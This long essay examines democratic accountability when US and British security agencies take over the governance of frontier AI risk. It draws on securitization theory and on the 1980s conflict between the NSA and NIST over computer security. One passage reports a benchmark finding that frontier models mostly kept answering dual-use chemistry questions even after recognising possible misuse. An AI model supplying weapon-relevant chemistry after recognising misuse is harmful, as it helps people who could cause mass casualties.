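# Democratic accountability when security agencies govern AI risk

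## What does it mean to move AI risk governance into security agencies?

Governments have begun to judge how dangerous new AI models are and to limit what companies may do with them. Britain and the United States created the first public bodies for this work in 2023 and placed them in civilian departments, the science ministry and the Commerce Department respectively. Since 2025 governments, especially the US government, have given part of the work to security agencies, meaning bodies whose main business is intelligence, defence or protection against hostile actors. The most prominent is the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the US Defense Department. In other cases a civilian office has kept the work but done it under laws that Congress wrote for national security.

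The models at issue are mostly frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. Officials worry that such a model can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, or can help a novice make a chemical weapon. Security agencies have dealt with dangers like these for decades, which is the case for involving them. Critical security scholars use the term securitization for the process by which officials come to treat an issue as a matter of security. They warn that parliaments and the public can then lose their say in decisions about the issue, often through unannounced administrative work. Whether they are right about AI depends first on which work has moved to security agencies and in what sense it has moved.

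### The work of governing AI risk

The US car-safety regulator runs crash tests with dummies, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. One civilian agency does all of this openly. Governing AI risk involves similar work, but different bodies can take on different tasks.

Somebody has to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous enough for special treatment. This threshold might be a test score or the amount of computing used in training, and it determines which companies face scrutiny at all. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the decision to the director of the NSA. The director uses a classified test of hacking ability and must consult several other officials, some of them civilian (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence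 Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

Governing AI risk also requires testing the models. In October 2026, Scale AI and the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, CAISI, released DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for AI) of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models through it. The best answered roughly two thirds of the questions correctly, and models mostly went on answering even where they had recognised a possible misuse, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Although this is a civilian project, Scale withholds the test data, because a model that has seen a test in training can do well on it without being any more capable. Any competent tester keeps such secrets, but can still publish results, as Scale did when it announced its overall findings.

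Whether to publish test results is a separate decision from whether to run the tests. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) reports that the standards institute NIST, CAISI's parent body, released the centre's comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals. In June 2026 Ted Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials about press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing such findings, and asked them to let it publish its research where possible. In November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing. However, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, NIST invites public comment until 22 February on a draft about measuring how much an AI model adds to what its user could do alone. Outsiders can therefore still comment on how the centre should run tests, but its findings on particular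 models stay inside government.

Civilian status does not guarantee openness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the civilian agency access to major models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

Restricting release is the strongest of the tasks, and few testing bodies can do it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) observes that the British institute cannot block a release it considers unsafe, or even require access to a model beforehand. Order 14409 likewise creates no mandatory licence. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence before any foreigner could access two Anthropic models. The company could not separate foreign users from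 the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Finally, someone chooses the "trusted partners" who get a powerful model before everyone else. Early access is meant for defense, so that a bank or a hospital can find and fix its own weak spots before attackers have the same tool. Being on the list is presumably also worth money. On 26 June 2026, Commerce relaxed its restriction only for certain partners, and another developer launched new models to a small group whose names it had given the government. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes both events.

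Civilian bodies and security agencies can also share any of these tasks. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set up CAISI in its present form, he gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations and told it to develop methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Where no government body does the work, the developer does it or pays someone else to. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies agreed in December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

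### Label, institution and legal authority

People who complain that AI governance has "gone over to security" may mean a change of label, institution or legal authority. A change of label alters a body's name and stated purpose. A change of institution gives the work to a different agency. A change of legal authority puts officials, perhaps the same ones as before, under a different law with different procedures. Any of these changes can happen without the other two.

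In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It remained a civilian body without powers of compulsion, and the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. However, the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), also excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus and added joint research with the interior ministry. A few months later, Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left it inside NIST. Paulo Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. He may well be right about the priorities, but a renamed office in the same department still answers to the same superiors and legislature,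 which matter more than its name in determining who can hold it to account.

The June 2026 order gave the NSA responsibility for the threshold but little legal power, because developers submit their models voluntarily. By contrast, the Anthropic restriction came from a civilian department acting on security grounds. The Secretary of Commerce signed the letter, which Mayer Brown notes relied partly on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Classifying the restriction only by which agency acted would make it civilian regulation and overlook its unusual security grounds.

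Control may also shift while all three stay where they were on paper. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the November story that ABC News carried, that staff at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but if they are right, the change would not appear in any statute or organisation chart.

### From 2023 to December 2026

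President Biden signed a broad order on AI on 30 October 2023. Britain founded its institute that November, and an American institute followed under Biden. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the two renamings came in February and June. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails for government testing, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. Order 14409 followed on 2 June and the Anthropic letter on 12 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). On 3 August the White House declared its voluntary testing framework final but released neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). That autumn the administration, which now preferred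 the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator of competition and consumer protection (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the task force's chairs and the heads of the companies agreed on the first deadlines under a nonbinding safety accord, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

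### What accountability means

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean openness, good conduct or simply good government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an agency, has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office, can question the actor, dispute the answers and then pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Later writers shorten this to information, debate and judgment.

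The consequences can be as mild as bad publicity, and the forum itself need not impose them. An auditor who finds waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency. For Bovens, a sanction need only be possible, but without that possibility the actor is only providing information.

Suppose a medicine regulator approves a heart drug, and two years later hospitals report liver failure among patients who take it. A legislative committee summons the head of the agency and requires her to bring the trial data and her reviewers' notes, including a memo that flagged odd liver readings. Members ask why she approved the drug anyway. She answers that the numbers were too small to mean anything, and they put that to a statistician, who disagrees. The committee can then censure her publicly, press the minister to dismiss her, or start rewriting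 the law to require a longer trial for the next such drug. The committee needs the memo to know what to ask, the hearing to get her explanation, and these powers so that she can't simply ignore its criticism.

Real medical regulation comes fairly close to this. Rost, who applies Bovens's conditions to several AI regimes, rates the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) accountability for AI-based medical devices as strong, citing public summaries of its decisions, a database of reported harms, congressional oversight and the power to order recalls. These are one analyst's ratings, as he acknowledges, and this one combines two relationships. Device makers answer to the FDA, and the FDA answers to Congress. Debate about AI safety mostly concerns the first kind, whether companies answer to government, but the subject here is the second, whether the body that judges the models answers to anyone.

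Bovens's definition excludes some things that people often count as accountability. Publishing a report is not enough, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. Consultation, such as NIST's call for comments on its draft, is not enough either, because it gathers views before a decision and obliges nobody to defend the decision afterwards.

The definition does not, however, require the forum to meet in public. A committee of legislators cleared to read secret files could satisfy every condition, so a classified programme can still be accountable. Whether that accountability is democratic depends on who sits in the forum and how they are connected to voters. Defenders of the American arrangements can fairly say that the NSA's director answers to an elected president. But the same president gave the agency the task, and a forum reviewing its own decision has little reason to scrutinise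 it closely.

### Judging AI models and using them

Overseeing agencies that judge AI models is a different problem from overseeing agencies that use AI for surveillance or war, though the two are easy to confuse. Three days after Order 14409, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, telling defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats the two documents as parts of one cautious turn, and politically they may be. But the memorandum concerns what agencies do with AI, which puts the people they watch or target at risk. It forbids unlawful surveillance of US citizens, for instance, but the privacy group EPIC's response, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses its assurances on civil liberties as lip service. An agency that judges models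 can go wrong by passing a dangerous one or holding back a harmless one, and the harm then falls on the developer, its customers, or anyone whose computers an attacker can reach.

Critics of the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute sometimes confused the governance of AI risk with the military use of AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the British institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the military use of frontier AI. That may prove correct, but the government had announced the partnership as a way to assess the models' risks, and who checks those assessments is a separate question from who checks the armed forces.

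Both problems arise at the NSA. In August 2026, a top official there said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), and Memorandum 11 is meant to give national security staff the most advanced ones. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. Under the June order, its director also decides whether that model counts as dangerous.

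## Why do critical security scholars say routine security work escapes democratic debate?

Critical security scholars study how an issue comes to count as a threat and who gains power when it does. *Reclaiming the Political* describes their shared commitment as the politicization of security, meaning they examine the assumptions behind a security policy instead of taking the threat as given. Their argument about routine work began as a correction to an older theory about public declarations of emergency.

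### From declared emergencies to office work

In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, published *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The book borrows from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. Similarly, a leader who declares that something threatens the nation's survival is also asking for permission to break rules that would otherwise bind her. If her audience accepts the claim, the issue moves from normal politics to emergency politics. The theory concerns only whether people accept the claim, so it applies whether the danger is real or imaginary.

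The Copenhagen School is inconsistent about what securitization requires. Rita Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, notes that one passage requires an existential threat, emergency action and a break with the rules, while another requires only that somebody argue that there is an existential threat. On her reading, an issue becomes securitized once the audience accepts the claim, but the Copenhagen School calls this "successful" only if extraordinary measures follow. A government body that tests AI models within its existing powers breaks no rules, so on the strict reading its work would never amount to successful securitization.

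The Copenhagen account is alarming, but it leaves room for opposition because a speaker makes a claim and an audience can refuse it. British MPs refused to support military action in Syria in 2013, a decision that PRIO's *Book review* of Andrew Neal's *Security as Politics* links to their experience of supporting the invasion of Iraq.

A second group, the Paris School, whose central figure is Didier Bigo, thinks that most security work involves no such declaration. Balzacq (2005) had already argued that speech act theory was a poor basis for studying security practices in real situations. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues (2010) object that the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to what politicians say. They point out that security talk often appeals to freedom, democracy and the natural order of things without mentioning an emergency. Meanwhile, police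 officers, soldiers, customs officials, intelligence services and the private companies that work for them do most of the important security work by collecting and exchanging data and sorting people into categories of danger. They also compete for the authority to decide what counts as dangerous.

Balzacq and colleagues' main historical example is the line between police and army. Over the nineteenth century, most Western states reserved their armies for war abroad and gave crime at home to the police. Since the 1970s, police forces have increasingly worked across borders, and soldiers have taken on counterterrorism at home. The scholars attribute this shift mainly to rivalry between the professions, and less to any dramatic change in crime or terrorism. They argue that it also weakened the belief that a democracy needs strong legal control over contacts between its internal and external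 security services. The US instruction for CAISI to develop test methods with the intelligence agencies creates a similar contact between a civilian laboratory and agencies that spy abroad.

Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, finds the field still divided into "philosophical" and "sociological" camps after 35 years of debate.

### Little security nothings

In *What's in an act?* (2011), Jef Huysmans called these routines "little security nothings", meaning practices and devices that seem banal. He argued that they have largely displaced the politically striking speech acts of the Copenhagen theory. In *The Politics of Insecurity*, he had earlier argued that security policies grow gradually out of what came before.

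Suppose an immigration office builds a database of visa applications. A year later, a memorandum lets the police search it in serious cases. A contractor then adds software that matches applicants against police records and scores each match. Staff who are short of time start calling in everyone above a certain score for questioning. The office now treats some applicants as suspects, but it is hard to say when parliament should have voted on that. The database was a clerical tool, the memorandum an arrangement between two offices, the software a purchase, and the cut-off a way of managing the workload, so a member of parliament who objected to any one of them would have seemed fussy.

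The nothings matter for democracy because a parliament refuses things by voting down a bill, a budget or a request for emergency powers, and if no single act is decisive, it has nothing to vote down. In *Democratic curiosity in times of surveillance*, Huysmans (2016) responds to a study for the European Parliament on how much surveillance democracies can tolerate. This framing assumes that parliaments could enforce a limit if they had the will. Huysmans doubts that they could where surveillance is banal and dispersed and no clear centre decides or controls it, because democratic institutions are built to restrain a different kind of power. His 2014 book, *Security Unbound*, raises the same worry about the management of risk in many areas of life, none of which need involve a national crisis.

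Huysmans admits that some surveillance is less elusive. In 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by state security institutions, and parliaments demanded answers. Huysmans calls this a classic case of democratic contest but warns against treating it as typical. The Snowden case may be the better model for the governance of AI risk. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed openly, names the official who decides which models count as dangerous. Congress can easily find a programme with a named head and a starting date, even if it struggles to learn what happens inside. Huysmans's argument fits the work around the programme better, such as choosing test questions, passing results between offices and reporting informally to the White House.

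### Speed and exclusion

Claudia Aradau objects to security procedure for a different reason. In *Security and the democratic scene* (2004), she argues that deciding whether to treat something as a security issue means choosing a type of politics. Democratic politics has universal norms and slow procedures, while security politics is fast and works by excluding an enemy. Slow procedures give people who weren't involved in a proposal time to learn of it and object. A rule that applies to everyone also gives everyone some standing to complain about it, whereas a person whom the state has cast as an enemy is unlikely to get a hearing.

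Aradau and Huysmans describe different kinds of security politics. Aradau writes about exceptional politics, which is quick and visible, while Huysmans's "nothings" are dull and accumulate over years. A government could engage in either without the other. Both make it hard for outsiders to object, because an emergency leaves them no time and routine work gives them no obvious occasion. AI policy may contain both. The licence requirement on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, less time than a legislature usually needs to arrange a hearing, while methods for testing models develop over years.

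In *No way out* (2006), Andreas Behnke replied to Aradau that security helps constitute politics and that she underestimates how central it is. If he is right, democratic politics is never free of security, and supporters of democracy would have to ask how to control security work.

### The argument in premises

None of these scholars sets the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction would be:

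Critical security scholars start from the premise that parliaments and the public control policy mainly through identifiable decisions, such as a bill, a budget vote or a declared emergency.

Premise 2: Much security policy takes shape through small administrative steps, none of them important enough to become such a moment.

Critical security scholars also argue that the professionals who take the individual steps in routine security work have expertise and information that outsiders lack, so outsiders cannot easily see the combined effect of those steps.

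Critical security scholars argue that the steps in routine security work together settle questions that people in a democracy would normally want to debate, such as whom or what the state treats as dangerous.

Conclusion: Security professionals settle some questions of this kind without democratic debate.

The first premise is the weakest, because accountability in Bovens's sense mostly happens after the decision. A committee can review a programme two years in and press for changes. A parliament that missed every small step could therefore still catch up, unless the third premise also holds and the committee does not know what to ask for. So the argument depends at least as much on closed expertise as on the smallness of the steps, although the phrase "little security nothings" emphasises the latter.

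If the conclusion holds for AI, the record should contain these signs. Legislators will not have voted on the measure, or on how officials are using an older law. Officials will have introduced the policy in many steps that they describe as technical. The people able to judge those steps will work for the agencies or hold security clearances. Objections will come late, from people who learned of the arrangement through a leak or by suffering its effects.

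It would count against the claim that routine security work escapes democratic debate if a legislature amended the threshold for dangerous models before it took effect, or if outside scientists reran the government's tests and disputed the results. NIST's request for comments on its draft testing method is a modest example, since critics can object while the method is still open to change. No single sign proves much, and the lack of a vote is weak evidence for the claim because legislatures never vote on most of what governments do.

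### Must security work avoid scrutiny?

Paul Roe argues that routine security work need not escape democratic debate. In *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* (2012), he criticises colleagues for accepting a fixed logic of security that derives from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. In Floyd's summary, Roe shows that lawmaking can itself be part of extraordinary politics, especially when a government fast-tracks a bill and parliament votes on it hastily. Floyd adds that when liberal democracies securitize an issue, the executive now rarely acts alone outside the law, and governments more often obtain new laws that spell out what they may do.

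A hasty vote may not involve much scrutiny. More importantly, Roe's point applies only to measures that need a bill. It refutes the claim that security and parliamentary procedure are incompatible, but it leaves the argument about routine security work largely intact, because officials who already have the powers they want don't have to ask parliament.

Floyd's definition of the exception poses more problems for that argument. It covers new laws and emergency powers, but also a state's use of its existing security apparatus on an issue new to that apparatus. By this standard, asking the NSA to decide which AI models are dangerous was exceptional, even if it was done through ordinary paperwork. A scholar who calls it routine may be overlooking a decision that Congress could have challenged at the time.

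Wæver also asked Huysmans how an observer can tell that a routine is security work if nobody declares an emergency. An intelligence analyst and a marketing analyst, for example, may run the same software on similar data. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, similarly complains that the Paris School gives little guidance on telling security practices from other political ones. Without some rule, critics can apply the word "securitization" to any administration they dislike.

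Floyd considers securitization complete when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or a subordinate changes what they do, and the person cites the threat to justify the change. The change can be small and within existing law. The new focus of Britain's AI Security Institute would probably qualify, because ministers cited security risks. Scale AI withheld the test data for its chemistry benchmark to protect the test's validity, so that decision would not count. Because Floyd's rule requires a stated justification, it misses the unplanned drift that most concerns Huysmans. Floyd expects that even secretive governments will leave justifications in their orders to subordinates, and she may be right, but researchers cannot read those orders if they are classified.

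Bourbeau thinks scholars should stop choosing between exception and routine. A public declaration can mark a critical juncture, a choice that a country cannot easily reverse, and routine work then makes that choice even harder to undo. Practices may also develop first and be legitimised by a speech later. He finds both exception and routine in the way France came to treat migration as a security threat after the Cold War.

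This compromise damages the democratic argument because critical junctures are moments when a parliament can act, so the second premise would hold only for the periods between them. Huysmans's defenders could answer that by the next juncture the databases exist and people have built careers on them, which makes refusal much harder than it would have been at the start. That seems plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the original because it concedes that parliament gets a chance to act. Researchers can check it by asking how hard it would have been to stop a programme at different dates.

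### When avoiding debate might be justified

Floyd thinks emergency measures are sometimes permissible, for instance against a highly lethal infectious disease, whereas the argument so far assumes that escaping debate is bad. *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022) discusses her theory of just securitization, which adapts the rules of just war. The theory permits such measures only against an objective existential threat, and only to protect something morally worth protecting. The people using them must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must outweigh the harm, and the measures must be more likely to work than less harmful alternatives. Further rules govern how people carry out the measures, and they must stop once the threat has gone.

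The criminologist Ian Loader agrees with her that critics of securitization tend to assume the threat is inflated and rarely explain how they know. The complaint also applies to AI. Someone who objects to a role for the NSA needs a view on whether frontier models help attackers break into computers, because if they do, a slow public procedure has drawbacks.

But Floyd's theory is of limited help with accountability. She leaves out legitimate authority, a standard requirement of just war theory, because she wants to cover actors other than states. A security agency could therefore meet all her criteria without any elected body approving its actions. The criteria are good questions for a forum to ask, but somebody still has to set up the forum. Floyd hopes the public will use her theory to hold officials to account, but people would need evidence about the threat to do that. When a test is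 classified, the agency has that evidence and the public does not.

### Security, secrecy or delegation?

The argument that routine security work escapes democratic debate can't be disproved when it is stated loosely, because a critic can make any outcome fit it. If parliament did not vote, the work escaped debate, and if parliament did vote, a critic can say that officials had already made the real decision. A critic can also take public silence as a sign that nobody noticed, or protest as a sign that people noticed too late. A fair test has to specify beforehand which decision matters and what would count as timely debate about it. It also has to compare security work with civilian work of the same kind, because there are two other, more ordinary explanations for a lack of debate.

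One explanation is that legislatures delegate technical decisions to specialists. They rarely vote on how much of a contaminant may remain in drinking water, or on how a car-safety agency should position its crash-test dummies. Modern governments normally make such decisions in many small technical steps without a vote, so finding the same pattern in AI testing is not evidence of anything specific to security.

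The other explanation is secrecy, which also occurs outside security agencies, as NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI showed. If the public learns as little from such an agreement as from a classified benchmark, then the problem is secrecy, and the remedy is disclosure, whichever agency runs the tests.

Delegation probably explains why most of these decisions are made without a vote, and secrecy why much of the expertise behind them is closed to outsiders. Security could still have a separate effect in two ways. Officials may find secrecy easier to defend when they can say that disclosure would help an enemy. Security law may also remove procedures that normally accompany delegated power, such as a public comment period or a duty to give reasons that a court can review. Unless it does, the critics are describing bureaucracy in general rather than something that ordinary delegation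 cannot explain.

Late objections can also succeed, which scholars who make this argument tend to understate. *Making Digital Surveillance Unacceptable?* (2021), which Aradau wrote with a colleague, examines public campaigns against mass surveillance and the cases that opponents brought before the European Court of Human Rights. People could contest the surveillance only because they had found out about it.

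### The language of American AI policy

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied securitization theory to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", counted the labels and recorded which ones occurred together. Of the codes they list, "security" was the most common, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" had 255.

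An analysis of 25 texts found two ways of talking about AI as a security issue. Threat-based language identifies an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes harm that might arise in future and calls for precautions, often through regulation. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was mostly risk-based, with 20.32 percent of its labels being "regulation" and 1.60 percent "militarization". In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 3.34 percent were "regulation" and 10.67 percent "militarization", and the report mentioned China 696 times. Texts from scientific organisations more often described a danger to humanity as a whole. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, treated AI as a matter of ordinary politics.

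Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the difference within government reflects each body's mandate and perhaps which president was in office, though they call the evidence for the latter inconclusive. They prefer risk-based language because it lets officials handle AI through conventional policymaking without a permanent sense of emergency. In their view, the government can require developers to report their test results, as Biden's order did, without securitizing AI, since drug makers and the aviation industry face similar demands. They think securitization would probably be necessary for the government to register and control every AI system above a certain capability.

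For Huysmans, security work escapes parliament's reach by turning threats into routine. A follower of his would therefore worry about risk-based securitization, the option Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer, in which bureaucracies turn exceptional threats into matters of routine regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count this as a step towards normal politics, although they concede that it can make insecurity feel permanent.

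Their study cannot show who is right, because it measures language. They chose official documents and public statements by people with authority, and routine work, such as changing a test protocol, generates few of those. They also looked for government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the frequency of security language in the sample is weak evidence of how common it is in AI policy generally. They submitted the article in November 2024, before most of the institutional changes that now need explaining. Floyd argues that researchers who want to identify securitization must also study what officials do, through interviews, observation and analysis of policy.

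The sample gives reason not to infer democratic control from vocabulary. Among the documents for which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report the share of "militarization" labels, the highest share, 43.7 percent, was in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which works for the legislature. The National Security Commission, which referred to China hundreds of times, advised both Congress and the president. Biden's order had the mildest language of the three, but he issued it without a vote.

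## Have legislatures ever kept control of security matters, or taken them back?

Legislators in Britain since the 1980s and in the United States since 1984 have taken up security matters that their predecessors left alone, and the US Congress once passed a law to take computer security work away from the NSA. This record is better than we would expect if routine security work usually escapes democratic debate, since legislatures would then seldom gain control of it and would find it even harder to take back from a security agency. It is harder to say how much control the legislators gained, because in the American cases security agencies later recovered some of their influence with much less publicity.

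### Busier committees in Britain

Andrew Neal, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, used archives and interviews with politicians to study how the British Parliament has dealt with security since the 1980s. Security was once a closed field of secret intelligence and military decisions. Neal argues that it has since become a normal part of professional political life, according to the summary in Foucault News, *Andrew Neal, Security as Politics. Beyond the State of Exception* (2019). He presents this as a direct challenge to the critical security scholars who treat security as the opposite of politics.

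Part of his evidence is the growth of committee activity. The University of Edinburgh's page *Professor Andrew Neal* lists a 2018 article whose title calls this pattern "politicization by volume". The phrase suggests that security can become politicized as ordinary parliamentary work accumulates, without a major confrontation between MPs and ministers. This is nearly the reverse of Huysmans's "little security nothings", since many small parliamentary steps might add up to oversight.

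Neal explains politicians' interest in security partly through Machiavelli's *fortuna*, the unpredictable events that can make or ruin a career. An MP who ignores security may lose her seat when something goes wrong. Sundaram, in *Review*, accepts that this may be true of Britain, where ministers score highly for integrity, but doubts that it is true of many other countries. Neal has also compared Britain with Australia, but their parliaments are too similar for the comparison to resolve Sundaram's doubt.

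A more basic objection is that the number of inquiries doesn't measure how much control MPs have. An inquiry that made ministers rewrite a bill counts the same as one they ignored. In Bovens's terms, inquiries provide information and debate, but counting them doesn't show whether the decision-maker faced any consequences. A rising count also doesn't show that MPs oversee a larger share of the government's security work. If the number of inquiries doubled while that work quadrupled, MPs would oversee a smaller share of it.

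Decisions that MPs changed are better evidence. In November 2005 the House of Commons voted by 322 to 291 against letting the police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, and settled on 28 days. The government also lost the 2013 vote on Syria, a matter that, as PRIO notes, politicians had previously left to security professionals. But ministers had asked for a vote each time, so these defeats show only that parliaments can refuse a visible request, which Huysmans never denied. Neal's argument about volume does apply to routine work, but the evidence of consequences is weakest there.

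### The 1984 directive on computer security

The American contest over computer security is a closer test case because the work was dull and technical, largely writing standards for how government offices should protect their data. It also involved the NSA and NIST, which both now test AI models. NIST is a civilian laboratory in the Commerce Department, and was called the National Bureau of Standards until Congress renamed it in 1988.

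On 17 September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), covered both classified systems and those holding "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of these systems, with authority to review and approve all standards. The Commerce Secretary would still issue the civilian bureau's computer security standards, but only those that a steering group approved. The national security adviser chaired that group, and the Commerce Secretary had no seat on it.

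An assistant to the NSA's director wrote in an internal memorandum that the agency had "engineered" the directive, according to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*. However, there was a decent case for it. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable to abuse, error or fraud, and the NSA knew far more than anyone else in government about protecting data. In June 1985 the auditors told Congress that the directive was a positive step towards a policy framework, according to GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985).

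The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records the hearings that followed. Representative Dan Glickman, who chaired the subcommittee, observed that the White House could avoid the Administrative Procedure Act, public notice and congressional oversight by issuing what would ordinarily be a regulation as a national security directive. Congress had long let specialists write computer standards without putting them to a vote, but Glickman objected that the security label removed the procedures that normally came with that delegation.

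Witnesses disagreed about how closed the process had been. The inspector general of the health department, who led a government-wide study of computer crime, testified that he had not seen the directive and had no input into it. A former Treasury official who had worked on it replied that the review took nearly a year and that all government agencies had been invited to the meetings. Defence officials added that cabinet members sat at the top of the structure. The committee below them wrote the operating policies, and defence and intelligence agencies held 12 of its 22 votes.

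Glickman introduced a bill in June 1985 to give the civilian bureau the lead on research and training. The House considered it at the end of the session under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill failed.

### How Congress took the work back

On 29 October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a second directive that defined "sensitive". The definition included national security and "other Federal Government interests", such as economic, financial, agricultural and technological information. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the civilian bureau, told Congress that the definition covered any data worth spending money on.

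This drew businesses into what had been an argument between agencies. The president of Mead Data Central, which ran the Nexis news database, warned that military control over unclassified information could bring his industry to a halt. Banks protected electronic payments with the Data Encryption Standard, which the civilian bureau had published, and the NSA had announced that it would not recertify the standard after 1988. A BankAmerica manager testified that this was already slowing the development of secure payments. Engineers worried about scientific exchange, and the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions to restrict information.

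On 16 March 1987 Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the second directive after negotiating with the committees handling Glickman's new bill. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology attributed the withdrawal partly to the witnesses' opposition. It still continued with the bill because it wanted to put civilian authority in statute rather than rely on the administration's promises.

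The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the civilian bureau responsible for standards that protect sensitive unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate", and the committee explained that it could depart from NSA guidelines when civilian agencies needed something else. The president could disapprove a standard but could not delegate that power. If he used it, he had to notify two congressional committees and publish the decision. The Act also created an advisory board that reported to Congress as well as to the agencies. The board had a chairman and twelve other members, eight of them from outside government and at least one from the NSA.

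*Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) reported that representatives of the information industry called the law "a tremendous step forward". The law is also the clearest counterexample to the claim that security work escapes democratic control. Congress had not debated NSDD-145 before it was issued, but it found the document, questioned the people responsible and changed the law in a little over three years. The new rules also specified who had to notify whom if a president overruled the civilian experts.

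### The 1989 memorandum

The Act required the two agencies to cooperate without saying exactly how. In late March 1989 the NSA's director and Kammer, by then acting director of NIST, signed a memorandum of understanding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989). It created a working group of three members from each agency to review all planned techniques for protecting sensitive information before the public saw them and make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the president through the National Security Council, but nothing could proceed until it was resolved.

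In May 1989 Socolar, a senior GAO official, told a House subcommittee that the memorandum seemed to give the NSA more than the consulting role in the Act (Socolar, 1989, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*). Congress had required public notice when a president rejected a standard. Under the memorandum, a president could block a standard before the Commerce Secretary issued it, without having to notify Congress. NIST replied that the review covered only new research projects. Socolar answered that even then the NSA could seriously delay work that NIST thought justified.

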